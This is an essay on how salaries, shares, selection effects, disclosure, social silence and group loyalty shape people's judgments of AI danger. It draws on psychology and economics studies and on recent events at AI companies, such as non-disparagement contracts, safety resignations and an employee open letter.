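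An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by giving randomly chosen participants free access to a good AI system for several months, then asking all participants about jobs and about catastrophe. The two questions should be separate because a person can learn from using AI that it does her work well without learning much about whether anyone can control it.

Experimenters could also easily apply Finucane's method to AI. They could tell a random half of participants that a new AI system had made several important scientific discoveries, say nothing about its safety, and ask everyone how dangerous such systems are. Careful reasoners might become more worried, because a system that can do more good can often do more harm. If the good news made participants less worried, a greater liking for AI would explain the change better than the evidence they were given.

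## What income and career do to judgments of risk

In the 1930s the novelist Upton Sinclair wrote that it is difficult to get a man to understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". If he was right, an engineer who earns her living from AI will have trouble seeing that it is dangerous. Participants in Stoetzer and Zimmermann's climate experiment showed no such trouble when $20 was at stake, but a salary is much larger and lasts for years.

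Suppose every engineer at an AI company says that its product is safe. Their stake in the company may have changed what they believe, which is what Sinclair had in mind. Some of them may instead be worried but hide it to protect their jobs. Or the stake may have changed nobody, because the worried engineers never applied or have already left. A law protecting engineers who speak up might bring out hidden worries, but it would reveal none if the engineers believe what they say. If selection explains the agreement, outsiders can find the missing opinions by asking people who turned the job down.

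### Assigned to one side of a lawsuit

An experimenter can rule out selection by assigning stakes at random. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired business students and randomly made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students read the same 27 pages about the case. They had half an hour to settle, and each ran up $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they failed, a judge's ruling would apply. The judge had read the same pages and awarded $30,560, but the students didn't know that.

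Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward if the guess was close. In the team's earlier experiments, plaintiffs' guesses had averaged almost twice as much as defendants'. This time, in the 26 pairs who received no special instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than their opponents on average. Being on one side had apparently changed what the students believed. Selection can't explain the gap, because nobody chose a side, and the students probably weren't just saying what suited them, since an exaggerated guess would have lost them the reward.

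Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace self-serving bias to the selective way people evaluate information. In one experiment they review, students who learned which side they were on only after reading the case file disagreed with their opponents much less than students who knew beforehand. If the same holds for AI, an engineer who studied the arguments about its dangers before joining an AI company may judge them more fairly than a colleague who first read them as an employee.

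The students were arguing a case, so the role of advocate may have biased them more than the reward did. That would make the result more relevant to an AI company's lobbyists than to its engineers. But Babcock and Loewenstein also found self-serving judgments of fairness among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, who were negotiating real contracts. The role may also help explain why these students were biased when Stoetzer and Zimmermann's participants were not. It may also matter that 27 pages of testimony contain plenty of evidence for either side, whereas a question about how many scientists doubt climate change leaves little room for selective reading.

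Babcock and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by asking the students in another 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The gap fell to $4,676, a gap that could easily be chance in so small a sample, and only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Telling students about the bias had not worked in an earlier experiment. Those students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. The researchers doubt that people would learn otherwise from experience, since someone who keeps getting less from judges than she expected can blame the judges.

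### What the mortgage managers bought

In the years before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, managers at banks and investment firms packaged home loans into securities and sold them around the world. Afterwards, many people suspected that these managers had known house prices would collapse and had kept quiet to protect their bonuses. In emails uncovered by lawsuits, people who worked on the securities called them garbage.

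Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this suspicion by examining what the managers did with their own homes. A manager who expects a crash might say nothing about it at work, but she has good reason not to buy a second house. The researchers took 400 mid-level managers from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in early 2006 and used public records to trace the homes they owned between 2000 and 2010. For comparison, they did the same for 400 analysts who covered large companies outside home building and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and had also profited from the boom, while the lawyers matched the managers in age and location.

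House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. The managers, as a group, did not sell before the fall. In 2005, for every 100 homeowners in each group, managers gave up 2.4 homes without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for analysts and 6.0 for lawyers. Managers also made 12.1 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one per 100 homeowners that year, compared with 7.0 for analysts and 8.2 for lawyers. After the researchers adjusted for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the gap between managers and analysts was unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between managers and lawyers could have been. The differences in 2004 and 2006 were smaller. Over the whole period, the managers' return on their housing was about 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts'.

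Once prices were falling, the managers were quicker than either of the other groups to sell homes they had bought during the boom. If they had expected a crash but bought the houses anyway, to enjoy them, because they had so much bonus money, they should have kept them. They also borrowed about the same share of the price as other buyers, so they do not seem to have been planning to leave the losses with their banks. Cheng and colleagues could not see the rest of the managers' finances, and some managers may have been betting against housing in other ways, although this was difficult and expensive.

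The typical manager, then, was probably not keeping quiet about a known danger. But the study measured only managers' expectations for house prices in general. Someone can believe that prices will keep rising and also know that a particular bundle of loans is bad, so the emails and the house purchases may both accurately reflect what people thought. Similarly, an AI engineer could be sincerely optimistic about the technology while keeping quiet about a test that one of her company's models had failed.

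The study doesn't show why the managers were so confident. Their jobs may have made them optimistic, or optimists may have gone into the mortgage business, and Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all the evidence rationally might have missed the bubble. They found that the 161 managers at firms that issued the securities did worse with their own homes than the 239 at firms that invested in them. One would expect this if people came to believe in what they were selling, but the managers had chosen which kind of firm to work for. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also reported that property lawyers did better with their homes than the managers. This suggests some people who knew the market well, and had less reason to believe in the securities, saw trouble coming, though the lawyers may just have been luckier.

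It would be hard to repeat this study with people who work in AI. A manager who expected a housing crash could protect herself by selling her house, but an engineer who expects AI to kill everyone can't protect herself by selling her shares. She might sell them anyway, to enjoy the money while she can, but many people who aren't worried about AI would also sell to avoid keeping all their savings in one company.

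### Scientists and who employs them

Surveys of scientists study people with real careers and expertise, but their major weakness is that nobody assigned the scientists to their employers at random.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Independently of their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government also saw greater risks than business consultants and those who worked for federal organisations or private research laboratories.

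*Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) evidently describes the same survey. The scientists lived in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities, and at least two-thirds of those who received the questionnaire returned it. Only 25% of them saw extreme risk or a lot of risk in storing nuclear waste permanently, compared with 56% of the local public.

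Federal scientists don't earn a share of the profits from nuclear power, so money alone is unlikely to explain why they worried less than university scientists. Many federal scientists in those two states probably worked for laboratories that existed because of nuclear technology. Employees can have a personal stake in their organisation's purpose and in the years they have spent working on it.

Experts' judgments of risk can differ greatly by employer. *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (Lynn, 1986) reports interviews with 136 occupational health doctors and hygienists. Lynn asked them whether a substance conclusively shown to cause tumours in laboratory animals should count as a cancer risk to people. Of those who worked in industry, 27% said yes, compared with 52% at universities and 69% in government. In industry, 80% believed that cancer-causing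 substances have a threshold dose below which they do no harm, compared with 37% in government. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological evidence either way. On Kunda's account, wishes can influence judgment most when a question is open in this way.

The scientists may also have disagreed before they took their jobs. Lynn found that 74% of the industry scientists had voted for Ronald Reagan and 56% called themselves conservative. Across her whole sample, conservatives were more likely to believe in safe doses. Industry may attract conservative scientists or prefer to hire them. Very few of the industry scientists wanted weaker environmental rules, and 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose, so they were not just repeating their employers' views.

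Politics doesn't seem to explain the nuclear survey's results so easily, because Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was a good predictor of legislators' views on the risks of nuclear waste but not of scientists' views. However, *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) cites several other studies in which scientists' views of technological risk correlated with their political and social values.

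*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports a survey of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. They were also somewhat more confident that animal tests can predict effects on people. But when a test indicated that a chemical causes cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to people.

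Someone who distrusts animal tests on principle should distrust the reassuring ones too. The industry toxicologists seem to have trusted animal tests until the tests produced bad news, much as the readers in Kunda's experiments found fault with research that threatened them. Experimenters often look for cancer by giving animals far larger doses than people ever receive, so a toxicologist might reasonably trust animal tests in general and doubt the high-dose ones. But if that were the reason, we would expect university toxicologists to doubt them just as much.

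Related surveys in two other countries also found an association between toxicologists' judgments and their employers. In Canada, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that toxicologists' technical judgments were associated with where they worked, their sex and their general outlook on society. In Britain, *Evaluating chemical risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1997) found that toxicologists in industry thought better of chemicals than those at universities did. Overlapping teams conducted the three surveys, but Lynn independently found much the same pattern.

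These scientists were answering researchers' questions, not speaking for their employers, so most of them had little reason to hide their views. The surveys therefore suggest that people in industry really believe the risks are smaller, but they can't show how much of that belief people already held when they took the job.

### Ninety-four per cent against thirteen

Published conclusions can differ even more than private opinions, because a company can influence which opinions reach print. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with links to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those 31 (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Ten of the other 75 articles (13%) reached that conclusion, although both groups had broadly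 the same research to draw on. When Barnes and Bero took account of each article's quality, topic, year of publication and peer review status, only a link to the industry was associated with concluding that passive smoking is not harmful.

Articles by authors with tobacco industry links were about seven times as likely as other articles to find passive smoking harmless. Of the 31 articles with such links, 29 reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75. *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news report, stated that they were 88 times more likely to do so, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The odds were 29 to 2 for articles with industry links and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of roughly 94, which falls to 88 after adjusting for other factors.

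A company can pay an author to write something he doubts, but it can also look for one who already agrees with it, so tobacco money need not have changed anyone's mind. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, reviewed a book of the same name whose author had argued for many years that passive smoking is not a hazard. Law complained that the book did not mention the author's work as a consultant to the tobacco industry. A reader can't tell from this whether the consultancy influenced the author's views or he was hired because of them. If an industry pays enough sincere experts who already agree with it, the published literature will favor its position even if every article is honest.

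An AI company that wants a reassuring review of its safety measures has the same options. It can choose a reviewer known to be relaxed about AI, and not rehire her if she turns out to be more worried than it hoped.

### Shares that vest

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. The shares usually vest, which means the employee comes to own them in stages as she keeps working there. Suppose a company promises an engineer shares worth $2 million, vesting evenly over four years, with nothing due until she has been there for six months. If she resigns after five months, she gets none of them. At six months she receives $250,000 worth, and then about $42,000 worth a month.

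If the company triples in value, each further month she stays will bring her about $125,000. Resigning therefore costs her the most when the company is doing best. At an AI company, that may also be when its systems are becoming powerful enough to worry her.

Vested and unvested shares put different pressures on an employee of an AI company. She loses the unvested shares if she leaves, even if she says nothing about safety, so they give her a reason to stay and perhaps to persuade herself that staying is right. She keeps the vested shares after she leaves, but their value still depends on the company. If public alarm about AI led to strict regulation, she could lose a lot of money even years after resigning.

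In September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned on social media that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked there for four months and that the company's shares begin to vest after six months. "I left before any of my equity vested," he told her. Mills points out that other researchers who had previously resigned from AI companies over safety had worked there for years and had presumably received shares before leaving.

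Coxon insisted in his post that these fears were not a marketing stunt. The timing of his departure is good evidence that he was sincere, since he no longer had shares that would gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful, but he could still be wrong about the danger. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Rules that slowed the whole industry would probably reduce their value, while a scandal that hurt only Anthropic might increase it. His is also only one case, and the news does not cover employees who had the same worries and waited another two months.

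Some people with a lot to lose have spoken out without quitting. According to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives': Another AI employee quits over safety concerns*, a more senior Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at under 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan for dealing with AI that is beyond human control. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to regulate the technology and slow it down. The heads of some of these companies also warn about the danger, perhaps partly out of self-interest.

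So a salary clearly doesn't prevent people from understanding that AI might be dangerous, but it could still make them less worried. The remedy proposed in the letter would also be relatively cheap for the people who signed it, because regulation that slows every company equally would reduce the value of an employee's shares less than if her own company stopped while its rivals carried on.

Surveys of AI researchers show at most a modest difference in views by employer. In Field's survey and the University College London one, people in industry were somewhat more likely than others to call fears about AI overblown, but the gaps look small compared with the one Lynn found in views on animal tests. Neither survey shows whether people with more equity are less worried. University researchers may also have a stake, such as a grant from an AI company or hopes of a job at one.

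### Who joins and who leaves

Working for an AI company could have a large effect on how people judge AI risk even if employees of these companies differ only slightly from people who work elsewhere, because fear of AI also influences who takes the jobs. It keeps some people out but draws in others who hope to make the technology safer from the inside. Anthropic, for example, was founded by OpenAI employees who were concerned about safety there and left to start a company they thought would be more responsible.

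Suppose that half of all AI engineers are worried about catastrophe. A company with a reputation for caution hires 40 engineers, 30 of whom are worried. Over the next few years, 10 of those 30 come to believe, because of their shares and their loyalty to the company, that things will probably be fine. Now 20 of the 40 are worried, the same proportion as in the profession. A survey would find no difference between this company's engineers and others, even though the job had changed the minds of a third of those who arrived worried.

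A company with no such reputation might hire 10 worried engineers and 30 unworried ones. Its staff would look complacent in a survey even if working there had no effect on anyone. If the most worried people resign each year, average worry among those who remain will also fall without anyone becoming calmer.

To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. They could ask engineers about AI danger before they start a job and again a year or two later, even if they have left. If the people who stay become less worried, selection can't be the reason. But they might have learned something reassuring about the company's systems.

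Researchers could use equity to compare people who have the same evidence but different financial stakes. An AI company's value can jump overnight when it raises money, so an engineer who joined just before the jump may hold shares worth several times as much as those of a colleague who joined just after, though the two do similar work and see the same test results. If those with larger stakes gave lower estimates of the danger in an anonymous survey, the stake would be the most likely cause. If their estimates were the same but they were less willing to speak in public, the money would be affecting what they say. If resignations over safety tended to come just after shares vest, equity would be keeping worried people in their jobs for longer.

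This comparison should include only people hired within a few months of each other, because those who joined earlier might have had more faith in the company. Nobody appears to have published such a study, and it would need an AI company's cooperation.

### When advisers admit their interests

The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is to require people to disclose what they stand to gain. Three-quarters of the articles that Barnes and Bero collected did not disclose their funding. If they had, readers could at least have asked whether the money mattered. Disclosure also makes research like Barnes and Bero's much easier.

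Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which students guessed the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another student who could examine the jars closely. The guessers earned more if they were accurate. When the advisers also earned more if the guesser was accurate, they suggested about $16 on average. When the advisers instead earned more if the guesser went too high, they suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if the guesser did.

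The guessers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but not nearly enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They did worse than the guessers who had not been told, and their advisers did better. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure increased exaggeration. Advisers may expect the other person to discount their advice and raise their figures to compensate. They may also feel that, having given fair warning, they are free to pursue their own interests.

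The guessers had a difficult task, because they could know that an adviser had a stake without knowing how much it had changed her advice. Readers have the same problem when an AI researcher reveals that she owns shares in the company she is writing about. They might ignore the disclosure or dismiss everything she says, including things that only an insider could know.

Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. An engineer paid in her employer's shares can't avoid the conflict without changing jobs. But an outside expert who tests AI systems can refuse to own shares in the companies that make them, and requiring her to disclose her interests would give her a reason to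 refuse.

The lawsuit experiment suggests another approach for people who can't give up their stake. Before engineers settle on the conclusions of a safety report, their company could require them to list the best reasons to think those conclusions are wrong. Listing weaknesses nearly closed the gap between plaintiffs and defendants in the experiment, although the students had only a few grade points at stake and the engineers might have millions of dollars.

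## How silence, ridicule and group loyalty hold concern down

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, the smoke came through a vent and slowly filled the room while the experimenters watched through a one-way mirror. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors instructed to ignore it.

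Latané and Darley also put three ordinary students together. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke made them cough. Many of those who stayed later said they had thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, so being with others seems to have changed their beliefs as well as their actions.

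The usual explanation is that each student tried to seem calm while looking to the others for signs of alarm, so everyone saw a room full of calm people. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not.

Other people's calm can be reasonable evidence that there is no danger. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance of a fire, and that a person would stay seated 25% of the time if there were one and 75% of the time if there weren't. If two other people decide independently, seeing both stay seated is nine times as probable without a fire as with one, so her estimate should fall to 10%. But if they are sitting still because she is, she learns almost nothing from their calm.

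Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the experiment to AI. He points out that smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm, yet people who would hesitate over the smoke leave when the alarm rings. He thinks they leave because the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that the others know it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He expects no such signal for AI, and thinks people waiting for one are mostly afraid of looking silly.

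One reader replied that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, which would make training more important than common knowledge. The comparison with AI is also loose, since the students sat in silence for a few minutes, whereas AI researchers have argued in public for years. In 2011, Peter Fischer and colleagues combined decades of bystander experiments and found that the presence of others held people back less when an emergency was clearly dangerous. If AI danger works the same way, other people's calm should matter most while the evidence is ambiguous and less after an obvious disaster.

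### Wrong about the neighbours

Researchers can easily measure pluralistic ignorance by asking people what they think and what they believe others think. In a classic case, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students in the early 1990s how comfortable they were with drinking on campus. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of their surveys with a total of 468 students, reports that students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others were. The two averages would have matched if students had judged one another correctly. Students who felt that their views differed from those of other students also tended to do less about it.

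People also underestimate how many others support action on climate change. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found in 2022 that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but that people estimated the figure at 37% to 43%. In a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries, published by Peter Andre and colleagues in 2024, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but the average guess about others in the same country was 43%. People who have no idea may guess near 50%, and so underestimate any large majority, but that doesn't explain why the average guesses were below 50%.

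A better objection is that people may have exaggerated their concern, since a survey doesn't make them pay the money they promise. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested for this in *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* (2021), using list experiments in Germany and the United States with more than 3,600 people in each country. In a list experiment, half the participants see a few harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as a denial that humans cause climate change, so nobody has to admit agreeing with it. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

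Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer found that people understate their disbelief in human-caused climate change when asked directly. The understatement was particularly large among the richest fifth of Americans and among supporters of conservative parties in Germany. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove scepticism is widespread. Still, some of the apparent pluralistic ignorance about climate change may come from people who overstate their concern to pollsters because of social pressure. If so, their neighbours' low guesses about how many people are concerned are closer to the truth than they look.

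Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for AI. Pollsters regularly ask Americans how worried they are about AI, but not how worried they think their neighbours are. Surveys of researchers provide some indirect evidence, because if many researchers were hiding a fear of extinction from their colleagues, some of them should reveal it in their answers. Few respondents to the University College London survey named existential risk as their main worry, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, takes the survey to suggest that researchers are not concerned about it. The survey has the weakness already described as a measure of how likely they think extinction is. It is better evidence against a large hidden fear across the profession, at least in mid-2024, although the staff of a few leading companies might be an exception.

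### Who will speak first?

In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a theory called the spiral of silence, in which people who believe their opinion is unpopular keep quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look even less popular, so more of the people who hold it keep quiet.

People are slightly more willing to voice an opinion when they think others share it. In 2018 Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between perceived support for an opinion and willingness to express it, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in willingness. The link was stronger when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about something that affected them directly. Many of the studies asked people only what they would do in an imagined conversation, so the effect could be larger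 or smaller in a real staff meeting with a manager present.

Ridicule may add to the pressure, even on people who only witness it. In experiments that Leslie Janes and James Olson published in 2000, students who had watched someone make fun of another person were more inclined to conform and more afraid of failing than students who had watched someone make fun of himself. An engineer who hears colleagues laugh at a "doomer" might similarly decide to keep her own worries to herself. So could a sceptic who hears AI safety researchers laugh at anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The experiments were small, involved students, and did not measure whether anyone stayed silent about a danger.

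Even a weak tendency to wait for others can silence a whole group. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model of crowds that applies equally well to an office. Suppose that among 100 worried engineers, one will speak up unprompted, another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. The first engineer speaks, which prompts the second, and soon all 100 have spoken. But if the first engineer also waited for one other person to speak, nobody would.

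If the engineer who needed to hear from one colleague instead needs to hear from two, the first engineer speaks, nobody follows, and the other 99 stay silent. The two groups are almost identical, but an outsider would conclude that one office is alarmed and the other has a single crank. For the same reason, an outsider who sees 100 engineers speak up can't tell how strongly most of them feel.

### Contracts against criticism

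Some people who have worked at AI companies kept quiet for a more straightforward, financial reason. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticising the company and even from acknowledging the ban (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that he also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within a week, OpenAI released most former employees from the ban, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

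The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they couldn't know that it wouldn't. The ban on mentioning the agreement also misled everyone else. Someone who noticed that few former employees criticised OpenAI might have concluded that they had seen nothing alarming there, when some of them were staying quiet to protect their savings.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves. Six of the 13 signed anonymously,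 The Hill reports. They asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report risks, welcome open criticism and not retaliate against people who spoke up. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because those laws focus on illegal activity and, as The Spokesman-Review explains, many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

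American law had changed only a little by August 2026. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose a safety risk, but only if the risk is "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would have a lower threshold, protecting anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee a year later, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

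Sayidali and colleagues support these proposals but want them to go further. They are not neutral, since one of them, Karl Koch, runs an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers, but they identify specific gaps. The proposals would stop companies from enforcing secrecy agreements against whistleblowers, but not from asking employees to sign them. A government audit in March found that sweeping agreements deter people from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know a court would throw them out. The bills also leave unclear whether cancelling someone's equity counts as retaliation, and they don't cover unpaid outside researchers who test AI systems.

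Even with better laws, employees would have to guess what happened to colleagues who raised concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she thought was risky. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Colleagues who can't tell whether that is true may keep quiet just in case.

### A thousand names at once

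On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although headlines such as ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) gave that impression.

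John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. That is very close to what Yudkowsky says a fire alarm does. Because so many names were published together, nobody had to speak first and alone, as the first speaker in Granovetter's office does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the number of signatures as strong evidence that concern was more widespread than he and others had thought. If people who follow AI closely had underestimated it, employees may have too, though one commentator's surprise is weaker evidence of this than a survey would be.

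The letter is a poor guide to how many employees are worried. Mowshowitz quotes a first-day count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn and put signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The other employees may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or not seen the letter in time. Signing was unusually safe because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names.

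Group pressure could even have added signatures. An Anthropic employee might have signed to fit in after seeing that her chief executive and several founders had. Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, which could explain its high rate of signing without any pressure.

The wording doesn't show how worried the signatories are. Mowshowitz thinks its ambiguity was deliberate and right, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, accused the signatories of "softpedaling", complaining that "emerging risks" could refer either to AI systems that hack other companies or to machines that replace humanity. The text suited both Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two months later with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and people with much milder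 concerns. An engineer who reads the list learns that more than a thousand of her peers want a way to slow AI down if necessary, but not whether they think the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

### Taking the group's side

The people described so far know what they think but keep quiet. Loyalty to a group might also change what people think. Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence in a way that keeps one in good standing with one's group. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who developed the idea, argues that it can serve a person's interests. Someone who is wrong about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with them about it. This is Caplan's argument about voters with a social penalty added, and it applies equally well to AI danger.

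Kahan and colleagues tested the idea by showing 1,111 Americans a table of results from an imaginary trial. For some participants, the trial was of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of the patients who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but someone who looks only at the 223 could conclude that it works. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the numbers supported the ban in some tables and counted against it in others.

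People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, but on the gun control problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their side than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate participants. Kahan concluded that people use their skill with numbers to defend their group. If so, technical training might make AI engineers better at explaining away evidence that their colleagues would dislike.

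Later studies do not support the most striking part of this result. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 2017 and found that politics affected people's answers, but did not find a larger effect among numerate people. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American public.

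Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook also criticise the design of such experiments. Experimenters can randomly assign which table a person sees, but not which party she supports. Democrats and Republicans already believe different things about guns, and a person who is confident that a ban reduces crime might reasonably take a second look at a table that suggests otherwise, even if she had no loyalty to her party.

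In three studies, Tappin and colleagues measured people's existing beliefs and adjusted for them statistically. Political identity still affected how people judged the evidence, but it did not affect better reasoners more than others. Existing beliefs did seem to influence better reasoners more. Group loyalty therefore probably biases people, although statistical adjustment is less convincing than random assignment would be. There is little reason to think that clever people are especially prone to this bias.

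### Democrats, Republicans and accelerationists

Concern about AI in the United States does not yet depend on party loyalty. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that about two-thirds of the 1,330 citizens surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 said the government had done too little about AI, with roughly equal shares among Democrats, independents and Republicans. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and described AI as "not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how much they trust scientists to act in the public's interest.

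The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 50% of employed Democrats were worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Party loyalty might contribute to this gap, but Democrats and Republicans also tend to do different kinds of work, and a chatbot threatens an accountant's job more than a roofer's.

None of these questions was specifically about catastrophe, and agreement between the parties may not last. Americans were much less divided by party on climate change in the late 1990s than they later became. If one party's leaders campaigned for a halt to AI development and the other's campaigned against it, voters might start to adopt their party's view of the danger. Solution aversion could add to the division, because members of the party opposed to a halt would have a reason to doubt that one was necessary. For now, the whistleblower proposals have both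 Republican and Democratic sponsors.

Among people who work on AI, other loyalties may matter more than party. One such group is the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. An OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that it "won't sit right with everyone, particularly my accelerationist followers", and promised them that he would fight any permanent pause. He evidently expected disapproval from people whose opinion mattered to him, but he signed anyway. Someone in the AI safety community who came to think the danger was small might expect similar disapproval from her friends.

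Researchers could test whether these loyalties affect judgment by showing AI engineers the same safety test results and randomly telling each one that either accelerationists or safety campaigners had welcomed the results. The engineers would need to know that neither group had run the test, so that they had equal reason to trust the results in both cases.

### Getting people to speak

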